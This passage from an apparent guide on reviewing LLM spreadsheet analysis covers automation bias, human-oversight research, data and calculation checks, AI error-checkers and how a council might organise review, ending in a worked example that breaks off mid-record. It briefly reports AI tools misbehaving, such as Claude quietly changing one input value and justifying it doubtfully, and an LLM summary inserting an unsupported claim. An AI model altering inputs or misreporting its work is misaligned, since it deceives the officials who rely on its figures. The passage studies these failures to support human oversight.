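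Bonuses have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants 75p if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, a 20-cent bonus combined with instant feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Feedback may explain the difference, but an office can rarely provide it, because a council that could immediately tell the official that £22.50 was wrong wouldn't need a reviewer.

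### What a few more minutes are worth

Lijo models the chance of finding an error within V minutes of checking as 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find the error. If that average is five minutes, two minutes of checking gives a 33% chance of finding the error and ten minutes gives 86%.

In Lijo's example, a reviewer believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does, and so checks less. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. The manager can see the 12 minutes on a timesheet, but the extra work comes later, often in another department. An office can therefore keep cutting its checks for a long time while its figures for time saved improve.

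This result is modelled rather than measured, and the model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. That is not true of someone who doesn't understand what they are checking. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time spent and accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate after adjusting for age and other differences. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often medical experts showed automation bias, but it made the resulting errors larger.

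Reviewers miss more errors when the output is long or dense. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated LLM answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

### Does a human reviewer make a system safe?

Many laws and policies assume that human reviewers will catch an algorithm's errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that human oversight can do harm. Green argues that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. Training reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A human check also sounds reassuring, which helps agencies adopt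 systems they should have improved or rejected. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output is blamed, although senior managers chose the system.

Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The VA similarly stressed that people had reviewed every contract before cancelling it, although in reviews before the AI tool existed, staff had at most 255 characters to defend a contract. LLM makers also rely on human review when they tell customers to verify the output.

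Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where a judge can't look up the right answer. Reviewing a calculation should be easier, because an official with the council's workbook can recalculate contractor B's rate in a minute. That advantage disappears if the official has only the briefing, or if the dispute is over which kind of average to use.

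Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed and that people have caught automated systems' errors in practice. Green mentions a case too, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight reduces risk if the reviewer meets four conditions:

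- causal power, meaning that the reviewer can really change the outcome
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it
- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive and act freely
- fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk

These conditions explain the government cases well. At the NEH, the DOGE staff could spare a grant but had neither the knowledge nor the wish to do so. The agency's staff had the knowledge but weren't allowed to decide. The acting head of the VA's health service had the knowledge, the wish and the seniority to stop dangerous cuts, and succeeded.

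The experiments are harder to explain. Gu and colleagues' analysts had the data, the code, a reason to be suspicious and no incentive to approve anything, yet they noticed no problem in more than a quarter of the reviews of faulty analyses. Sterz and colleagues could answer that these analysts lacked epistemic access because they didn't know about the error. But if missing an error counts as lacking access, an organisation can't use that condition to predict who will catch one. The four conditions are a good list of what a reviewer needs, but an organisation can find out how much a particular reviewer catches only by testing them with known errors. Green similarly proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

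The two sides also partly agree about blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a reviewer morally responsible. By that standard, an official who received only the briefing, without the workbook or time to check it, would not be to blame for approving £22.50.

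## Checks on the data and the calculation

An official can't tell that the rate of £22.50 an hour is wrong just by looking at it, but can compare it with something else, such as the council's ledger, its timesheets or a second calculation. Each comparison catches some errors but misses others. Most of these comparisons take minutes on a file as small as the council's, and ordinary software can repeat them on thousands of rows.

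### What is in the file

The easiest check, done before any calculation, is to list every sheet, hidden row or column, filter, comment, picture and link to another file, and compare the list with what the LLM used. Excel's Document Inspector finds many of these items. A short script is more thorough, because Excel has a setting that keeps a hidden sheet off the usual Unhide menu.

For the council, the list would show a filter that hides site 4, or a second sheet with last year's costs. It wouldn't show why somebody hid the row, so an official would still have to ask.

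An LLM can draft the list, but a person should confirm it in the file. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) advises this for hidden sheets, rows and columns. Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute told ICAEW that he asked an AI tool whether a model had links to other files and got a wrong answer. The tool corrected its answer when he pointed out the links it had missed.

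### Row counts and control totals

A person checking row counts needs to know how many records there should be at each step. The council's sheet has six rows below its headers, but only four are sites, so code that adds up six rows has included the subtotals. After the four sites are joined with the list of site addresses, there should still be four rows.

Two mistakes can cancel out in the row count, though. If the address list has "Site 04" instead of "Site 4" and also lists site 1 twice, the join drops one row and duplicates another. The count is still four, but the costs now add up to £530,000.

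A control total catches errors in the total cost. The official compares the total used in the calculation with the £450,000 in the council's ledger, and neither £530,000 nor the £900,000 that includes subtotals matches it. The ledger figure must come from outside the workbook, because a total copied from the sheet would repeat the sheet's mistakes. The check doesn't catch the averaging error, because that calculation uses the right costs and hours.

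The size of the tolerance also matters. If the council accepts any total within 5% of the ledger, it accepts errors of up to £22,500, including the £6,000 typing mistake that removes contractor A's advantage. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tried several tolerances in a program that checks research claims. The program missed small planted errors at wider tolerances and raised no false alarms at the narrowest. Listing known differences, such as a late invoice, is better than widening the tolerance to cover them.

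Totals won't reveal a very small change to an input. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, gave Claude five written business problems and compared its workbooks' results with those of models they knew to be right, first with the original inputs and then with some of them changed. Claude built every model correctly, but in a case with about 100 data values it changed one value, which altered the final answer only in the sixth significant digit. Claude explained that the change made the calculation more stable, but Grossman, who knows the field, did not believe this. A program can find such changes in seconds by comparing each input with the source.

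### Repeated and extreme values

Sorting a column and counting its most common values takes one or two lines of code. These checks would have exposed the 1,100 veterans' contracts all valued at $34 million. They also catch an entry of 90,000 in a column of costs recorded in thousands, where the other entries are 120, 200 and 40.

The items this check flags still need investigating, because twelve payments of £10,000 may be a duplicated invoice or a year's instalments. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) reports that LLMs had substantial difficulty with imperfect tables even when they were given the locations of the errors. The check won't flag a mistake that looks ordinary, such as 126 for 120.

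### Calculating the figure by another route

An independent recalculation needs a written definition of the figure and a person or program that hasn't seen the first calculation. The council defines its figure as total cost divided by total hours for each contractor. Using this definition and the workbook, an official can calculate contractor B's hourly cost, £24.00, in a minute.

The official can also work backwards by multiplying each contractor's hourly rate by its hours, which should give its cost. For A, £25.00 × 9,000 hours is £225,000. For B, £22.50 × 10,000 hours is also £225,000. The sum, £450,000, happens to match the ledger total, so the official finds the error only by checking each contractor separately. The ledger has £210,000 for A and £240,000 for B. If a decision compares contractors, the council needs a control total for each one.

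The second calculation should start from the question and the source file. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined how AI agents had tested their own engineering code in 249 attempts that failed an outside test. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an unverified assumption. People also repeat errors or assumptions in their checks, as one of Gu and colleagues' participants did when checking the count of returned items.

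### Small tests and planted errors

A small table with a known answer can show which method a piece of code uses. If a contractor charges £100 for one hour at one site and £900 for 99 hours at another, total cost divided by total hours is £10.00, while the average of the two site rates is £54.55. If the same charges covered 50 hours at each site, both methods would give £10.00 and the test could not tell them apart. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* reports that tests that left out important cases were among the most common weaknesses.

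The official should run the LLM's saved code or formulas on the test table, since the LLM may write different code if asked again. To test the LLM itself, the official should invent a new example. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, found in 2025 that an LLM could solve a logic puzzle from one of his earlier papers but failed when the names and setting changed. He said in ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) that the paper was probably in the model's training data.

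Officials can test their checks by planting errors. They copy a correct workbook, duplicate a row or change a unit in the copy, and send it through the normal process along with some untouched files, which show how often the checks raise a false alarm. Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal a useless check, but too few to measure a good check's detection rate precisely. If the checks catch 15 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

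Planted errors also have to look like real ones. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether models can find mistakes in medical physics worksheets, but its planted mistakes often made a worksheet shorter. A rule based only on length would have found 38% of them.

### Changing the assumptions

To test the decision margin, the official lists the choices behind the figure, changes one at a time and sees whether the decision changes. For the council:

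| Change | A per hour | B per hour | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £23.33 | £24.00 | A |
| Average the site rates | £25.00 | £22.50 | B |
| Leave out site 1 | £30.00 | £24.00 | B |
| Leave out site 4 | £23.33 | £25.00 | A |
| Raise A's costs by 3% | £24.03 | £24.00 | B |

Three of the four changes reverse the choice of contractor, but the council's spending would have to be more than 11% higher to exceed the £500,000 limit. The official should therefore spend most of the checking time on the hourly rates and tell the committee that the result depends on how the council defines those rates.

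Changing the assumptions also exposes numbers typed into a workbook in place of formulas, because a typed rate stays the same when the costs change. It won't reveal an error that affects every version equally, or an assumption that nobody listed.

### Keeping a record

The council should save the question, the model's name and version, the code or formulas, the filters, and a read-only copy of the data. It can also store a hash of that copy, a short code computed from the file's contents. The hash changes if anyone edits even one cell.

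A record lets somebody rerun the calculation a year later and, if the result is different, find out whether the data or the method changed. It doesn't make the figure correct. In the Íslandsbanki sale, a saved copy marked with its time and purpose would have prevented the confusion over the order book.

The checks overlap less than one might expect:

| Check | Subtotals added in | Site lost in a join | 126 typed for 120 | Site rates averaged | Last year's sheet used |
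|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the file | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Row counts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| This year's ledger total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated and extreme values | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Recalculation from the same sheet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Small test with a known answer | If it includes subtotals | If it includes a mismatched name | No | Yes | No |
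| Definition written in advance | If it lists the rows | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the council has time for only two, a ledger total and an independent recalculation cover all five errors.

### Writing down the calculation first

Dutta and Moharir propose that an LLM write the definition itself, in what they call an execution contract. Before calculating anything, it states which tables, filters, joins, grouping and measure it will use. A contract for the council might be:

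```
Question:  Which contractor costs less per hour?
Table:     Sheet "Cleaning", rows 3, 4, 6 and 7
Filter:    Leave out subtotal rows
Join:      None
Group by:  Contractor
Measure:   Sum of Cost × 1,000 ÷ sum of Hours
```

An official who doesn't read code can see what this measure does, and would notice if it were defined as "average of the site rates". Software can check that the columns exist and that the code applies the filter, much as Yan and colleagues' RADAR system checks each operation against the data.

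Dutta and Moharir say that a record of a calculation is sound, or has trace integrity, if it meets seven conditions. It must state the calculation explicitly, in a form a computer can run, using tables and columns that exist. The operations must match the request, give the same result when somebody reruns them, and lead to the answer the user received. A reviewer must also be able to inspect the record.

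They recommend that the LLM write the contract before it sees any values, so that it can't fit the plan to a result that looks good. This is hard to do strictly with a messy spreadsheet, because the LLM has to look at the rows to find the units and subtotals.

### Right answers from faulty calculations

In their August 2026 test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, Dutta and Moharir also had the model write its query after a short summary in words or after a contract. A program compared each query's operations with those in the official solution:

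| Method | Correct answers | Records that passed | Correct answers whose record failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 (55.0%) |
| Summary, then query | 22 | 43 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 40 | 11 (45.8%) |

A wrong query, like the financial formula that was off by one quarter, can give the right answer by luck. For example, a query that fails to exclude trial accounts will still give the right answer if the database has none that affect the result.

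The percentages in the last column are uncertain because each rests on only 20 to 24 correct answers. The 95% interval for the contract method runs from 25.6% to 67.2% and overlaps with those of the other two methods, so the study doesn't show that contracts help. The model was also small. The checking program could reject a valid query that reached the answer differently from the official solution, so some of the "faulty" calculations may have been fine.

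The study also found a more serious problem: passing the checks was no sign of a correct answer. Across the three methods, 249 queries ran. Of the 122 whose records passed, 25% gave the correct answer, compared with 28% of the 127 whose records failed. One possible reason is that a query can contain the right kinds of operation and still use a wrong value in one of them. Some official answers may also be too strict. For now, the case for contracts rests on making the calculation easier for people to inspect rather than on evidence that they make answers more accurate.

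A contract can also be wrong from the start. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, found that code from GPT-6 Sol solved the wrong equations in 68% of the inputs that ran, even when the model wrote down its specification first. A checker that compared the code with the model's own reading of the request could carry errors in that reading into the code. Someone who understands the question therefore has to read the contract.

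People don't always change a plan when they get the chance. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of Copilot's plan mode at Microsoft with 24 people. The participants answered 88 of the tool's 99 clarifying questions, but only 10 changed the first plan. Their finished workbooks were similar to those they made without planning. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a personal budget, so the study didn't measure correctness.

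The answers to clarifying questions may be more useful than the plan. The researchers limited each plan to seven one-sentence steps without technical detail. A step such as "calculate the average cost per hour for each contractor" would fit that format without revealing the council's mistake, whereas a question about whether to weight the sites by their hours would reveal it.

### Asking an AI to find the errors

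Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 LLMs a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. The models found a median of 9, with a range of 2 to 12, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro found them all. Many missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500, an error that sorting the column would have exposed. On a harder sheet with four faulty formulas, the best model scored 3 out of 8 points for finding and fixing them.

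Those models are old now, but the 2026 models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* still had difficulty finding errors. The best scores were 56.6% of cells repaired for double counting and 37.7% for incorrect averages.

A checker that raises too many false alarms is also a problem. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) asked LLMs whether the accounts of large American companies were consistent. The test had 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with a planted error. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the LLM flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as wrong. The best run found every error and raised no false alarms, but it found only 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded, as they are in real reports.

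When most analyses are correct, a checker's false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors it finds. If 50 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, a checker that finds 80% of the errors will flag 40 of them. If it also flags 20% of the correct analyses, that adds 190 false alarms, and only about one alarm in six is real. Staff who investigate about five false alarms for every real error may stop investigating the alarms.

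AI checkers can miss more errors when they read more material at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% when it read one paper at a time but 2.8% in large batches, where it also invented errors. The test used papers rather than spreadsheets, but it seems sensible to give an AI checker one sheet at a time.

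Ordinary code usually catches more errors than an LLM when someone can write down the rule. In *From Prose to Properties*, a fixed program found all 553 planted faults, while an LLM with the same evidence found 61.8%. An LLM with a calculator found 57.7%, but it rarely used the calculator's result. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that fixed checks found all 27 planted faults and an LLM found 11. These perfect scores probably overstate the programs' ability, because the planted faults were of kinds the programs could test for.

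Rule-based programs and AI judges can catch more errors together than either does alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of medical AI agents. A rule-based program caught 71% of them, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two combined caught 97%.

AI checkers do best when they have the correct solution. The LLM that marked workbooks for Yen and colleagues had one, and it missed only four of 54 planted errors. An office checking a new analysis has no correct solution to give the checker.

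### Why models agree on wrong answers

A second model can find errors that the first one missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an LLM. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, found, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

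How much a majority vote among several models reduces errors depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. If three models were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all failed on the same questions, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

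Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote among models can't produce an answer that none of them gave. On one set of maths problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so no vote among them could be right on more than 94.8%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. The comparison is rough because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that comparing models in pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is.

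Asking one model a question repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Across the models tested, higher agreement was only weakly associated with correct answers. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the questions were much harder than the council's.

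Ten models given only the council's sheet would share the ambiguous word "average" and the typing mistake, as well as their training. Because none of them would have the ledger, one figure from it can be better evidence than nine more answers from the sheet.

Disagreement between runs is often more useful than agreement. ICAEW suggests asking the AI the same thing in a slightly different way and comparing the answers. If six runs give £24.00 for contractor B and four give £22.50, the official has learned that the question has two meanings. The official shouldn't just choose the more common answer, because a slightly different wording could have produced six answers of £22.50. The council has to decide which meaning it wants, write it down and run the calculation again.

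## How to organise human review

Choosing between two meanings of "average" can decide who gets the contract, so the council has to settle who makes that choice. It also has to settle who checks the LLM's work and when, and what happens if the checker objects. The most detailed guidance is *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, which covers all kinds of government analysis, including work done with AI. A companion document, the *Quality assurance maturity model*, applies to anyone who does government analysis, "whether they are an analyst or not", which includes an official who types a question into Copilot. Both documents give the recommendations of experienced analysts rather than experimental results.

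### How much review an analysis needs

The Government Analysis Function sorts analyses by risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it would do. If the risk is high, the organisation has to consider extra checks or, if those aren't possible, stopping the analysis. A low-risk analysis can go ahead with the checks already planned. An analysis needs less checking if it is only one part of the evidence for a decision, and more if its method is new.

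The guidance says analysts can rarely reduce the harm from an error, so they have to make errors less likely. But the people who take the decision can often reduce the harm by making it reversible. If the council gives all its cleaning to the dearer firm for three years, it will overpay for three years. With a break clause it will overpay for six months, provided somebody notices. The guidance doesn't list reversibility among its factors, but a council could sort its analyses like this:

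| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Chart for a team meeting: the person who asked the LLM checks it | Figure in a press release: a colleague checks it against the source |
| Serious harm | Monthly budget forecast: a colleague recalculates the main figures | Awarding a contract or ending a grant: full review and a signature |

No experiment shows where these boundaries should go, and the top-left box is less strict than the guidance, which calls for a separate checker every time. A narrow decision margin and reuse are both reasons for more review. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a UK government guide to quality assurance logs, warns that one-off analyses often become evidence for important policy decisions. A chart made for a team meeting needs a new review before it goes into a briefing.

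### Who does what

The guidance defines four roles:

| Role | Job | At the council |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks the question, agrees the method and accepts the answer | Facilities manager |
| Analyst | Does the work and checks it | Procurement officer, who prompts the LLM |
| Assurer | Reviews the work independently and reports errors | Finance officer |
| Approver | Confirms that the review was good enough | Director |

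One person can hold several roles in a quick analysis, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. Whoever writes the prompt is the analyst, even if the LLM does all the calculating.

The evidence for separating the prompt writer from the reviewer is indirect. Someone who has written a prompt has already decided what the question means, and has then seen the LLM's output match that interpretation. One of Gu and colleagues' reviewers ran into a similar problem by using the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should be.

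For the same reason, the assurer should start with the written question, the source file and the formulas, and read the LLM's summary last. Two experiments on checking AI answers support this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw relevant passages from the source did about as well as people with the whole document, and worked faster. People who saw an LLM's explanation were also quick, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing fact-checkers only the AI's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong.

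An assurer also needs the power to stop the work. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, for example, knew the grants but couldn't block the cancellations. Under the guidance, the assurer reports errors to the analyst and confirms to the approver that somebody has checked the work properly. A council could add a rule that no figure goes into a briefing without that confirmation.

Review time is easy to lose because it comes just before the deadline. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts and assurers to plan for it at the design stage. If they still run out of time, a written statement should give the known limitations. These rules about power and time are based on professional judgement, though the VA's rushed contract reviews show what can happen without them.

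### Before anyone sees the answer

The commissioner and the analyst should first write down the question, the measure and the acceptable margin of error, and the commissioner should sign the document. Dutta and Moharir's test did not establish whether this makes answers more accurate, but the assurer can then check the formula against the written measure.

The assurer should then look at the data and make an estimate, even a very rough one, before seeing the LLM's answer. For example, Contractor B charges £25.00 an hour at one site and £20.00 at the other, and 80% of its hours are at the more expensive site, so its overall rate must be above the midpoint of £22.50. An assurer who has written this down will question the LLM's answer at once.

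The order in which people see an AI summary and its source material seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence either way.

Making an estimate first gives only partial protection. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this, but on average they still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. They did so whether or not the advice was better than their own estimate, and they moved further under time pressure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful LLM persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer, even though they received feedback showing that it was unhelpful. In another experiment, with people who had been very confident, the figure was 21%.

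So the assurer should write the estimate down and ask for a reason if the LLM's figure doesn't fit, rather than average the two. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that any weighted average of two independent judgements will on average be more accurate than either one. That is too strong, because averaging a good judgement with a much worse one can make it less accurate. Averaging is also a poor way to treat a calculation, since halfway between £22.50 and £24.00 is £23.25, which isn't B's rate by any definition.

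### Approving the steps as well as the result

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether people oversee an analysis better when the AI divides it into parts they can edit. The researchers built two systems on GPT-4 Turbo and compared them with an ordinary chat that did the whole task at once. The stepwise system showed its assumptions for one small step, let the user change them, and ran the code before moving to the next. The phasewise system covered the whole task in three editable parts: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code.

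Eighteen people who knew Python each did six tasks, two with each system. The researchers had chosen tasks that all three systems got wrong ten times out of ten without human help. In one, the user wanted the top-rated Nivea products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands and the ratings needed cleaning. Participants knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. If they said they had finished while a mistake remained, the researcher gave them a hint.

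People felt more in control with the phasewise and stepwise systems than with the chat, and found it easier to check and correct the work. In 31 of the 108 tasks, across all three systems, they said they had finished when they hadn't. They needed 13 hints with the chat, 10 with the phasewise system and 8 with the stepwise one, but this difference could be due to chance. They took about as long with each. The study shows that editable steps make checking feel easier. It doesn't show that they reduce errors, though with only 18 people it could have missed a real reduction.

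Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Excel in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Their agent, Pista, pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows a formula once instead of highlighting every cell that the formula fills. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features. They completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% without it. They found 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, counting some that the tool itself had flagged. They could also explain the agent's actions in more detail after using Pista. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires taking part in the work rather than better review afterwards, but the success rates are too similar to support that.

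In each study, however, one participant felt less need to check the work after following the steps. An office that approves steps should therefore still check the result, preferably by having a different person do it. *MUSE* separates checking from analysis in software. It suggests several ways to verify an output, and the user picks one. Although an LLM still writes the checks, the tool runs them without involving the agent that did the analysis.

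It is worth pausing the analysis for the council to approve the choice of rows, the unit and the definition of the hourly rate. The council doesn't need to approve every edit.

### Making reviewers think

Some systems make reviewers answer a question before they can accept an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

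People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between individuals, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions. The paper's abstract says the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

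Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which such prompts reduced overreliance, although people found the most effective ones frustrating. But *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which prompts made automation bias worse or wore doctors out with alerts. An office could reasonably try one or two questions on its most important analyses, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard until it has tested them.

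Checklists have a long history in medicine and aviation, but the case for using them on an LLM's spreadsheet work rests mainly on professional judgement. A good checklist item needs an answer that the reviewer can get only by doing the check. For example, "Ledger total for B: £____" is better than a box marked "totals checked". Reviewers can also practise finding errors. The UK's energy department trains its staff on a model that contains deliberate errors.

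The evidence for independent review by people is better, since groups find more spreadsheet errors than individuals do. Giving the reviewers an LLM may not help. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave them seven hours to reproduce published results and look for coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams assisted by ChatGPT 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major errors. Teams in which ChatGPT led the work reproduced only 37% and took longer. The study used 2024 versions of ChatGPT. Current agents are much better at reproducing results, but this doesn't show whether they help people find errors.

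### How many rows to check

When an LLM extracts or labels thousands of rows one at a time, nobody can recalculate the result from a single total. A reviewer can check a random sample instead. If a share p of the rows is wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one error in n rows is 1 − (1 − p × d)^n. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs:

| Rows that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Rows to check |
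|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | 60% | 99 |
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | 60% | 498 |

The 60% is the average from Panko's review of spreadsheet experiments, so the larger numbers are probably more realistic.

A file can contain many errors even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. Suppose the council's LLM has read 2,000 invoices, and a reviewer who misses nothing finds no errors in a random sample of 59. The council can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 2,000 are wrong, but that could still be nearly 100 invoices. It should also check all the largest invoices, because a random sample may miss the one that matters most. If the reviewer finds an error, the council should look for its cause, since every invoice with the same layout may have the same mistake.

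Checking a sample of rows from the finished table can't reveal invoices that the LLM left out. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the data LLMs extracted from medical studies was mostly right but often omitted important information. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to sample the original invoices and look for each one in the table.

The arithmetic also holds only if each row can go wrong independently, which isn't the case when one formula fills all 2,000 cells in a column. If the formula always leaves out a tax, the first row checked will show the error and the other 58 will add nothing. If it fails only on credit notes, and three of the 2,000 rows are credit notes, a random sample of 59 will miss all three about 91% of the time. Every row can also be right while the formula that combines them is wrong, as when the LLM averages correct site rates without weighting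 them. A reviewer therefore needs to read a shared formula carefully once and test it on unusual cases.

### What review costs

Most research on how long it takes people to check LLM output comes from medicine, where people extract data from published studies. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the LLM and a human reviewer together took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than a person working alone. The LLM's data agreed with the human data about 90% of the time. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports 83 seconds per item with AI and 114 without, with slightly better accuracy when AI was used, but only two researchers took part. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, the average was 27.5 minutes with the LLM and 34.5 without,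 a difference that could have been due to chance.

These savings range from about a fifth to three-fifths of the time, but corrections can cancel them out. Suppose an official needs two minutes to enter an invoice by hand and 90 seconds to check one entered by the LLM. For 2,000 invoices, entry by hand takes 67 hours and checking takes 50. If 10% of the LLM's entries are wrong and each takes five minutes to correct, corrections add 17 hours and using the LLM saves no time. Checking a sample of 299 would take about seven and a half hours, so nearly all the saving comes from leaving most rows unchecked. That may be acceptable if the rows feed a total with a wide decision margin, but not if each row is a payment to somebody.

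Using an LLM is pointless when checking its output fully means redoing the task. In the council's comparison, for example, dividing two costs by two sets of hours takes less time than writing the prompt. A comparison done by hand would also need an independent check, so only review beyond that check counts as extra work from using the LLM.

An LLM can be useful as a second reviewer. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* proposes that one person and one AI extract the data separately and another person settles the differences. About 4% of the AI's data was made up. The person comparing the two versions would have a good chance of noticing made-up data, because nothing in the human version would match it. This arrangement saves time only if two people would otherwise extract the data.

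### The council's review, from question to signature

The facilities manager wants to know which cleaning contractor to keep. The decision involves hundreds of thousands of pounds and is hard to reverse, so it gets a full review. The manager writes down the question and the measure (total cost divided by total hours for sites 1 to 4) and signs the page.

The finance officer opens the workbook before anyone asks the LLM a question. Most of A's hours are at its cheaper site and most of B's are at its more expensive one, so the officer writes "A below £25.00, B above £22.50".

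The procurement officer has the signed page but shortens its wording when typing the prompt, and asks for the "average cost per hour". The LLM proposes a plan, which the officer approves because it uses the right rows and leaves out the subtotals. The LLM then reports £25.00 for A and £22.50 for B, and recommends B.

Neither figure fits the estimate. The finance officer clicks on B's rate and finds `=AVERAGE(C6*1000/D6, C7*1000/D7)`. This isn't the measure on the signed page, so the officer sends the workbook back. The procurement officer has the LLM replace the formula with `=SUM(C6:C7)*1000/SUM(D6:D7)` and make the same change for A. The rates are now £23.33 and £24.00.

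The finance officer recalculates both, matches the costs to the ledger and the hours to the timesheets, and works out how much A's costs could rise before B became cheaper. The officer also deletes a claim in the LLM's new summary that A's staff are more efficient, because nothing in the workbook supports it.

The director reads the record, asks what would change the decision, and signs:

```
Question:       Which contractor charged less per hour?
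Measure:        Total cost ÷ total hours, sites 1 to 4
Answer:         A £23.33, B £24.00
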